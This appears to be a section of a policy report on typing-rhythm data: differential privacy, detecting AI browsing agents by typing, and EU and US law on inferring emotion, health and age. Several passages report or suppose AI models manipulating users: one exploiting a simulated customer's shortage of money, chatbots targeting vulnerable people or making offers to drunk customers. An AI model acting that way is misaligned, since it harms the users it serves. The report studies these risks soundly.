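The smaller ε (epsilon) is, the less one person's data can change the result. The term δ (delta) allows a small exception to the limit, and when δ is zero the guarantee is called pure differential privacy.

Suppose an operator wants the average hold time of 1,000 users, and raises any value below 50 milliseconds to 50 and lowers any value above 300 to 300. Changing one person's data can then move the average by at most 250/1,000, or 0.25 milliseconds. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, the standard method adds noise with a standard deviation of about 0.35 milliseconds. The operator gets a nearly exact average, and changing one person's data makes no result more than 2.7 times as likely.

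Giving the same protection to one user's own average requires much more noise. That person's data could move the result by the full 250 milliseconds, so the noise would need a standard deviation of about 354 milliseconds. This would hide the 76-millisecond difference in Park's study, but it would also make the average useless for adapting the assistant to that user.

The protection weakens each time the operator collects a new figure. If the operator collected one every day for a month, it could average the noise down to about 65 milliseconds, and the combined ε would be 30, too high to guarantee anything useful. To keep the combined ε for the month at 1, the operator would have to add 30 times as much noise to each daily figure.

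Differential privacy therefore suits questions about groups, such as whether a new keyboard layout slows people down. It protects the people whose data went into the statistic, but an operator that holds someone's raw typing data could still use what it learned about the group to judge that person. None of the works cited here tests differential privacy on typing data.

A program can also break the guarantee through its timing. *A Framework for Differential Privacy Against Timing Attacks* (2024) warns that the time a program takes to run can reveal how much noise it added, which lets an observer subtract the noise. Making every run take the same time would prevent this but would limit how much data the program could process. The framework instead adds random delays to the running time, much as it adds noise to the result.

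### The conflict with fraud and bot detection

Banks and websites use the same signals to protect their customers. According to Monaco and Tappert, the Swedish company BehavioSec used typing and other behaviour to check more than 1.5 billion transactions for 15 million users of 20 banks in 2015. A customer who hides their typing rhythm from advertisers also hides it from a bank trying to recognise them.

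In Dehling and colleagues' tests, coarser timing mainly harmed honest users. When the clock rounded to 200 milliseconds, a system that checked identity by typing rhythm wrongly rejected people 32 per cent of the time, up from 7 per cent. It still accepted fewer than 0.3 per cent of impostors. Tests with a fixed password showed that the problem was worst when the system compared coarse times with a precisely recorded profile, as might happen when a customer turned on a privacy setting.

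Distinguishing people from software requires less detail. For *FP-Agent*, Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria (2026) had seven AI browsing agents and 56 students book a flight, shop and post in a forum on a test website. The table gives the average timing for the students and the agents that typed individual letters.

| Typist | Time between keys (ms) | Hold time (ms) |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 120.4 | 97.5 |
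| Skyvern | 9.5 | 11.3 |
| Browser Use | 5.3 | 10.2 |
| Manus | 1.4 | 52.9 |
| Claude for Chrome | 0.6 | 0.9 |

Claude normally filled in the text without typing and pressed individual keys only when told to. ChatGPT Agent and the Atlas and Comet browsers pasted their text. With all of the agents, the pointer jumped straight to each button without moving across the page.

Using only behavioural data, a classifier distinguished the agents from the students and from one another almost perfectly, with an F1 score of 0.999. The score fell to between 0.63 and 0.80 on a type of task missing from its training data, but adding browser and device details raised it to at least 0.93. Because the students were a narrow group, the study doesn't show how often such a classifier would misclassify a person who uses dictation or a switch device as an agent.

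Random delays of up to 100 milliseconds would probably not make a person look like a program, because people and current agents behave so differently. Withholding all key events is riskier, because several of the agents also produce text that appears without typing. A site could reduce the conflict between privacy and bot detection by deleting its records soon after deciding whether a visitor is human. The classifier's accuracy stopped improving after about three minutes of behaviour, or one minute when it also used browser details, so bot detection doesn't justify keeping months of data.

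Agents could also identify themselves with a cryptographic signature, using a system called Web Bot Auth, so that sites wouldn't have to study their behaviour. But the system is voluntary, and four of the seven agents didn't use it. Cloudflare's free bot controls fully blocked only one of the seven, although the researchers tested the controls before Cloudflare launched Precursor. Wang and colleagues expect agents to imitate people more closely in future, which would push sites to look for subtler signals and collect more data from everyone.

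An agent can protect its user's privacy as a side effect. If it fills in an airline's booking form, the airline receives the agent's typing rhythm instead of the user's, so it can't detect a tremor or hesitation over the insurance box. Even if the agent imitated human typing, the rhythm would reflect the software's settings rather than the user's health. But the user still types the request into the agent's own app, so the agent's operator may see the typing patterns that the airline can't.

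## Laws and oversight rules

Laws can apply when an operator records a behavioural trace, infers something from it or acts on the inference. Legislators wrote most of the relevant rules with fingerprints, cookies or telephone taps in mind, so whether a rule covers typing rhythm often depends on the wording of one definition.

### Recording the trace

Two EU laws usually apply to recording interaction data. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable person, including keystroke timings linked to an account. The operator must have a legal ground for collecting such data, state a purpose and collect only what that purpose requires. The ePrivacy Directive requires consent before a company reads information from a user's device, unless reading it is strictly necessary for a service the user has asked for.

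The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, interpreted "reading" broadly in guidelines it completed in October 2024. It included the use of web page code that makes the browser send back information from the device's sensors or programs. Under this interpretation, a chat page needs no consent to send a finished message but would normally need consent to stream key timings for a profile. A bank might argue that it needs no consent to check typing rhythm because the check is necessary for the secure service its customer asked for. The rule does not cover timings that never leave the device, but it does apply if an app analyses them there and sends the operator a conclusion such as "probable tremor".

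In December 2024, the French data protection authority, the CNIL, fined a property company €40,000 for excessive monitoring of its employees. The company's software counted employees as inactive after 3 to 15 minutes without a key press or mouse movement. The CNIL objected that people also work away from the keyboard, for example in meetings or on the phone. New York State law is less restrictive. Since 2022, it has required private employers to tell new employees in writing if they monitor email, phone or internet use, but this requirement doesn't limit what employers infer from the records.

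Americans have mainly used wiretapping laws against websites that record their visits. Session-replay software logs clicks, scrolling, typing and cursor movements so that a site's owner can replay a visit later. Plaintiffs argue that the software company is intercepting a communication. California's wiretapping law allows damages of $5,000 per violation, which encourages such lawsuits.

Lawsuits over session replay, which records visitors' cursor movements and other activity on a website, have had mixed results. In *Popa v. Microsoft* (August 2025), a federal appeals court rejected a claim about its use on a pet-supply website because the visitor had not shown concrete harm. The court compared the recording to a shop assistant watching customers. That comparison would be less convincing if a company had used the same cursor movements to check whether the visitor had a tremor.

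### Typing rhythm as biometric data

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, bans some uses of AI and sets requirements for others that it classes as high-risk. Several of its rules apply only to biometric data, which it defines as personal data produced by technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. According to the law firm Freshfields, the European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the bans count keystroke patterns as biometric data. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively (European Commission, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, 2025).

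The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) count a system as using biometric data if it infers emotions from the way someone types, but not if it infers them from the typed text. An employer could therefore break a ban by looking for anger in how an employee types an email, but not by looking for it in the email's wording. This is strange if the aim is to restrict the more revealing method. In the ExPerT study, text alone predicted expertise much better than timing alone, and the same may well be true of anger.

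The draft describes behavioural biometrics as distinctive movements and motor skills, and lists click patterns as one example. In 2025, ChatGPT's hidden notes contained usage statistics such as message length and active hours. These statistics probably don't fit the draft's description, though an operator could still use active hours to estimate when someone sleeps.

The GDPR defines biometric data more narrowly than the AI Act, covering only data that "allow or confirm the unique identification" of a person. Suppose an app stores only a user's average hold time of 95 milliseconds. Many people share that average, so it identifies nobody and isn't biometric data under the GDPR. It could still be biometric data under the AI Act if a system used it to infer an emotion.

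The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act*, an analysis of the ban on emotion recognition, questions whether the Commission may separate the AI Act's definition of biometric data from the GDPR's. Recital 14 of the AI Act, an introductory paragraph that guides interpretation but is not itself a rule, says the term should be interpreted in light of the GDPR. If the Court of Justice accepted that argument, many systems that infer emotions without being able to identify anyone would escape the ban.

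American definitions also focus on identity. The California Consumer Privacy Act counts "keystroke patterns or rhythms" as biometric information only if they contain identifying information. This definition would more clearly cover a bank that recognises customers by their typing than a chatbot that guesses they are tired. The law still gives Californians some protection against such guesses, because it treats inferences used to build a profile as personal information, and information about a person's health as sensitive.

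The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act lists retina and iris scans, fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of the hand or face, but not typing. Illinois residents can sue for $1,000 or $5,000 under the act. California's law covers keystrokes, but Californians mostly have to rely on regulators to enforce it.

### Inferred health data

Typing data that aren't biometric under the GDPR may still be health data. Article 9 of the GDPR prohibits processing data that reveal someone's health, religion, sexual orientation and certain other matters, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies. Three rulings by the Court of Justice suggest that a guess can be enough:

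- In case C-184/20 (2022), a Lithuanian law required officials' declarations of interests to appear online. The court held that a partner's name fell under Article 9 because a reader could work out the official's sexual orientation from it.
- In a 2023 case between Meta and the German competition authority, the court held that the protection doesn't depend on whether the information revealed is correct, or on whether the company wanted it.
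- In a 2024 case about an online pharmacy, it treated orders for medicines as health data even when the buyer was only probably the person who would take them.

None of these cases concerned typing, but together they make it hard for an operator to argue that "possible Parkinson's disease" isn't health data because the label is only a guess. A wrong label would also count as health data, which matters because most flags from such programs would be wrong. It is harder to say whether a keystroke log is health data before anyone draws the inference. Hold times can reveal a movement disorder in principle, so a strict reading would make almost every keystroke log health data, even one that a company keeps only to find software faults. A looser reading would protect people only once someone had analysed the log.

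UNESCO's member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. It covers brain recordings and other data that allow inferences about mental states. Its principles on consent and mental privacy could apply to an operator that used typing rhythm to estimate attention or mood. The recommendation isn't binding, so its effect depends on whether governments put those principles into their own laws.

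### Emotion, intention and tiredness

The AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions from biometric data at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The Future of Privacy Forum attributes the ban to the power that employers and schools have over people and to doubts about whether such systems work. Guidelines on the Act extend the ban to job applicants and people working from home. HCAMag's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces* reports that the ban covers emotions inferred from keystrokes. Employees may use such tools for their own training if the results don't reach human resources staff or affect promotion.

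The exceptions are narrow. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the safety exception covers protecting life and health, but not protecting property or preventing fraud. General monitoring for stress or burnout doesn't qualify as a medical use.

Recital 18 creates the largest gap. As reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 18*, it lists happiness, anger, shame and satisfaction among its examples of emotions and intentions, but excludes physical states "such as pain or fatigue", giving the example of systems that detect tiredness in pilots or drivers to prevent accidents. The exclusion isn't limited to safety, so it also applies to a call centre that infers tiredness from typing to decide whose contract to renew.

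A developer might rename an emotion as a physical state to avoid the rules. According to Hogan Lovells' *European Commission publishes long-awaited guidelines on high-risk AI systems* (2026), the Commission has anticipated one version of this, and a company can't escape the rules by describing an angry emotion as an "angry attitude". It is less clear how a regulator should treat a "low energy" score that combines tiredness with boredom or sadness. The typing studies are of little help because any of the three can produce the same slow interval.

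Lawyers also disagree about whether the ban covers inferring intentions. The Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers emotions or intentions, but the ban mentions only emotions. The Future of Privacy Forum therefore considers it unclear whether an employer may use biometric data to predict that someone is about to resign. Freshfields reads the Commission's guidelines as extending the ban to intentions, and the Dutch data protection authority takes the same view.

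Outside work and education, inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data is legal but will be classed as high-risk. Some ordinary websites show a pop-up when the cursor approaches the close button, based on a guess that the visitor intends to leave. If cursor movement counts as biometric data, as click patterns do in the Commission's draft, an AI system that makes this guess might be an emotion recognition system, though legislators probably did not have pop-ups in mind.

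The Act has separate rules for biometric categorisation, which means sorting people into groups by their biometric data. According to Freshfields, the Act bans this only when the aim is to infer someone's race, politics, religion or philosophy, whether they belong to a trade union, or their sexual orientation or sex life. The ban does not cover health, disability or age. Under the Commission's draft, sorting people by any other characteristic protected by Article 9 of the GDPR, including health, is high-risk. Article 9 does not cover age, so a company may estimate it from keystrokes for advertising or age checks without meeting the high-risk requirements, according to Hogan Lovells.

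| What an AI system infers from typing rhythm | At work or in education | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Anger or sadness | Banned, except for medical or safety reasons | High-risk |
| Tiredness | Not banned as an emotion; may be high-risk if used to evaluate workers | No specific ban or high-risk rule |
| Cognitive impairment | High-risk | High-risk |
| Religion or political opinions | Banned | Banned |
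| Age | Not high-risk in itself | Not high-risk in itself |

An operator also has to tell people when it uses emotion recognition or biometric categorisation on them. AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator, gives the example of a system that assigns people to an age group from an image of their face. Estimating age from keystrokes would presumably require the same notice. The operator must disclose that the system is operating, but not necessarily what it concluded about a particular person.

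### Acting on the inference

Two of the Act's bans apply to what a system does with an inference. Article 5(1)(a) bans subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, and Article 5(1)(b) bans exploiting someone's vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains that both bans aim to protect people's ability to make their own decisions.

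In both cases, the system must materially distort a person's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The distortion can be the system's objective or its effect. The ban on exploitation could therefore apply to a chatbot that learned to target vulnerable people because they gave it better ratings, even if nobody intended this.

The requirement of significant harm excludes much everyday exploitation. In Jiang, Li and colleagues' experiment, a model used a simulated customer's shortage of money to push a $150 voucher instead of a $420 refund. Lack of money is a vulnerability the Act recognises, but a regulator might not consider a loss of $270 significant. Recital 29 mentions harm that builds up over time, which would help against an assistant that did this to the same person every week, but less against a company that took $270 once from each of a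 million people.

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bars traders from knowingly exploiting a misfortune or circumstance serious enough to impair a consumer's judgement. This applies even if the consumer isn't old, disabled or poor. If a trader's system inferred the circumstance from how the consumer typed, that inference could help to prove that the trader knew about it.

In the United States, state laws often require businesses to disclose personalised pricing instead of banning it. New York's law, which took effect in November 2025, requires a business to state next to a price that an algorithm set it using the customer's personal data. The business doesn't have to reveal which data it used, so a customer wouldn't learn that a nine-second pause had raised the price. The National Retail Federation, a trade association, sued, arguing that the notice was compelled speech, but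 a federal judge dismissed the case in October 2025.

New York and California also regulate companion chatbots, New York since November 2025 and California since January 2026. Operators must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts and, in certain circumstances, make clear that the user is talking to software. California adds protections for users whom the operator knows to be minors. Neither law bans chatbots from replying to a goodbye with the emotional messages that De Freitas and colleagues recorded.

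The AI Act covers decisions about jobs, credit and similar matters through its high-risk rules, which require developers to manage risks, check data quality and make human oversight possible. According to Hogan Lovells, software that allocates work according to individual behaviour such as responsiveness can be high-risk, even if a manager makes the final decision. A tool that helps employees without pressing them to be more productive should not be high-risk if its output is visible only to them. Systems that score people for credit are high-risk, but those that personalise marketing offers for credit are not.

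California's privacy regulator has written similar rules for automated decisions. From January 2027, people will be able to get information about automated systems that make significant decisions on matters such as employment or loans, and often to opt out of them. Businesses must also assess the risks before systematically observing employees or job applicants to infer things like their health or performance. The rules do not cover most advertising and sales tactics.

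### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The European Union amended the AI Act with the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026). The regulation left the bans on manipulation, exploitation and emotion recognition unchanged. It postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems by 16 months, mainly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

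| AI Act rule | Date of application | Changed by the Omnibus? |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on harmful manipulation, exploiting vulnerabilities, and inferring emotions at work or in education | February 2025 | No |
| Duty to tell people about emotion recognition and biometric categorisation | 2 August 2026 | No |
| Duties for high-risk systems used in biometrics, employment and credit | 2 December 2027 | Yes, previously 2 August 2026 |

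In December 2026, an employer in the EU may not infer anger from its employees' typing. A company that infers cognitive impairment from typing doesn't yet have to meet the EU AI Act's high-risk requirements, although the GDPR applies. Systems already on the market when those requirements take effect generally don't have to meet them until their design changes significantly, which gives companies a reason to launch early.

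The European Commission's *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* were also still a draft in the summer, with consultation open until 23 July 2026. Hogan Lovells explains that the draft would classify a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its documentation and marketing consistently exclude high-risk uses. This could affect chatbots directly, because a company that advertised an assistant as able to sense users' feelings from their typing would struggle to claim that it had excluded emotion recognition.

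The Omnibus also changed who enforces the Act. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, now has sole responsibility for most AI systems, such as ChatGPT, whose developer also built the underlying general-purpose model. National authorities remain responsible for most companies that build a product on someone else's model, and for employers that use one. If a national authority suspects a violation by a company under the AI Office's supervision, it can ask the Office to act, and the Office must answer within four months.

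A new provision could help expose errors that affect some groups more than others. In exceptional cases, developers may use sensitive data to detect and correct bias if other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. They must restrict access to the sensitive data and delete it afterwards. A developer could then test whether its typing software produces more false alarms for people with arthritis or a tremor. The provision permits but does not require such tests for systems that are not high-risk.

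### An assistant that detects drunkenness

Suppose a shopping assistant infers from a customer's typing that they are drunk, then offers them an expensive holiday. In the EU, streaming the keystroke timings for this purpose would normally require consent under the ePrivacy Directive. The GDPR's explanation of health data includes a person's "physiological or biomedical state", so inferring drunkenness might also require explicit consent, and few customers would knowingly agree to either.

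The AI Act offers less protection. Drunkenness resembles the physical states in Recital 18 more than it does anger or shame, so the system probably doesn't count as emotion recognition. Drunkenness also isn't a matter of age, disability or social or economic situation, so the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities probably doesn't apply. The ban on manipulation might, but a regulator would have to show that timing an offer was a manipulative technique and that the purchase caused significant harm. A gambling site that encouraged a drunk customer to bet their savings would be easier to prosecute than a travel company that sold one extra hotel night.

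Consumer law is a better fit because the company knew, or believed, that the customer's judgement was impaired. Similarly, American courts can generally let someone out of a contract if they were too drunk to understand it and the other party had reason to know. A human seller on a website could rarely have known that a customer was drunk. Software that detects drunkenness would create a record of it, though the customer would still have to find out that the record existed.

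### An employer that infers cognitive decline

Suppose an employer analyses years of a 58-year-old accountant's typing and flags her as possibly having dementia. The AI Act bans employers from using AI to infer workers' emotions, such as sadness, but the ban doesn't apply here because cognitive impairment isn't an emotion. From December 2027 the system will probably be high-risk, both because it infers a health condition from biometric data and because it evaluates a worker. The Act would still allow the employer to use it if the employer meets the requirements for high-risk systems.

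The GDPR is a much greater obstacle. The flag is health data, and employees can rarely give valid consent because they may fear the consequences of refusing, so the employer would need another exception, such as one in national law on occupational health. Dismissing the accountant because of the flag could also be disability discrimination, and the low accuracy of typing tests would make the decision hard to defend.

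Regulators have acted against this kind of analysis before. In 2022, the Hungarian data protection authority told Budapest Bank to stop analysing emotions in recordings of calls by customers and employees, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The authority treated the voice data as ordinary personal data and still found several violations, so a regulator can intervene without first settling the definition of biometric data.

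In the United States, the Americans with Disabilities Act lets employers require a medical examination of employees only if it is related to the job and necessary for the business. Employers generally may not examine applicants before offering them a job. The federal employment regulator defines a medical examination as a procedure that seeks information about someone's impairments or health. Software designed to detect signs of dementia in how someone types fits that definition well. A general productivity score is harder to challenge under the Act, even if dementia lowers it.

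### A chatbot that estimates age

Estimating age has the strongest justification, because the result can protect children and operators are increasingly expected by law to know who is a minor. In the EU, a chatbot that used typing rhythm to estimate age would need a legal ground under the GDPR and would probably have to tell users. It would not be high-risk under the Commission's draft. A system like ChatGPT's may not use biometric data, since its documented signals don't include typing rhythm. If it doesn't, the AI Act's duty to inform people about biometric categorisation wouldn't apply.

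The GDPR's limit on processing unnecessary personal data is a stronger reason not to use keystrokes to estimate age, given the lack of evidence that they can distinguish 17-year-olds from 18-year-olds.

Under a California law due to take effect in January 2027, the person who sets up a device states the user's age, and the operating system passes an age range to apps. Children and parents can lie, but this method requires less profiling because apps don't have to study how a child types. Some duties in the state's companion chatbot law apply only when an operator knows that a user is a minor, so an operator might prefer not to find out.

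### Laboratories' own rules

AI developers' policies can cover conduct that the law doesn't, because they don't require significant harm or a particular vulnerability. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, forbids techniques that exploit people's psychological weaknesses. Companies that build on Claude may restrict what it does but may not direct it against the users it is serving. The constitution also states that if Claude is influencing someone in a way it wouldn't be comfortable disclosing, something has probably gone wrong. Claude would fail this test if, for example, it made a customer an offer because their typing suggested they were drunk.

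In September 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to the risks in its Frontier Safety Framework. This category covers models that could substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations and cause severe harm on a large scale. In April 2025, OpenAI had removed persuasion from the risks it tracks in its Preparedness Framework and said it would instead address it through its rules for model behaviour and product use.

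These policies are all weak against exploitation that depends on timing. A model can refuse an instruction to frighten a customer who seems tired, but if separate software detects the tiredness and prompts the model at 1:50 a.m. to write an ordinary offer, the model has no reason to refuse, because only the operator would know why the request came then. The developer could forbid this in its contract with the operator, but would need to inspect the operator's software to find out whether it was happening.

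### Proposals for outside checks

The least restrictive proposal is to tell users which signals an assistant uses. The AI Act and New York's pricing law already require limited notices. A fuller notice might list typing speed, pauses and local time, state what the operator infers from each and let the user see the result. This would make declared practices visible to users and give regulators a statement to check against the software. Retailers objected to New York's notice because they thought it would make customers suspicious of harmless discounts. People also click past notices they see every day, as they do with cookie banners.

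Purpose limits would restrict how an operator uses a trace even after collecting it lawfully. The GDPR contains a general rule of this kind, and the Commission's guidelines apply it strictly to emotion recognition at work, barring employers from reusing data collected for medical or safety reasons. If a bank records typing rhythm to stop fraud, a purpose limit could bar it from using those records to sell loans. Fraud teams may object that they can't always predict which data they will need. Violations would also be hard for an outsider to detect, since the records would sit on the same servers whether or not the sales department used them.

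An audit could detect such a use by its effects. In *Auditing Algorithms* (2014), Christian Sandvig and colleagues described "sock puppet" audits, in which researchers use software to impersonate users and compare how a service treats them. Applied to typing, the method would work as follows:

1. Researchers write one conversation and record people typing it normally, when tired and with one hand.
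2. They replay these recordings to the assistant from otherwise identical accounts.
3. They compare the prices, offers and wording that each group of accounts receives.

Because the text is the same in both groups, a consistent difference between them would show that timing had affected the assistant's behaviour. Smaller effects require more conversations to detect. If an assistant made a high-pressure offer in 10 per cent of conversations with normal typing and 20 per cent of those with tired typing, about 200 conversations in each group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance threshold. If the rates were 10 and 13 per cent, the researchers would need about 1,800 in each group.

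Such an audit could easily miss exploitation that depends on a personal baseline. A new account has no history, so the researchers would have to operate it for weeks before slowing its typing. Bot detection could also expose the test accounts, and a dishonest operator could then treat them well. Replaying recordings of human typing would reduce this risk, since current AI agents type very differently from people. A difference between groups would not always be harmful. For example, an assistant that gave slow typists more time would fail a test that required identical treatment.

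Companies often forbid fake accounts and automated use in their terms of service, and Sandvig and colleagues warned that researchers could face legal trouble for breaking these terms. In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed a "safe harbor" for AI research, under which developers would promise not to sue or suspend people who test their systems in good faith. Someone who wants to misuse a system could claim to be testing it, so Longpre and colleagues suggested having independent reviewers decide who qualifies.

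The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can voluntarily use to show that they comply with the AI Act, lists harmful manipulation among the risks that signatories must assess for their most advanced models. It also calls for independent outside evaluations in many cases. But the code mainly covers manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers, and its evaluations test models rather than the products built on them. To find out whether an assistant exploits tired customers, an outside evaluator would need the operator's event logs, the text its software adds to the model's input and the rules that decide when to make an offer. Companies may object that this access would reveal trade secrets and customers' private conversations. Evaluators could avoid most of the privacy problem by testing the real software with simulated users instead of reading customers'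 records.
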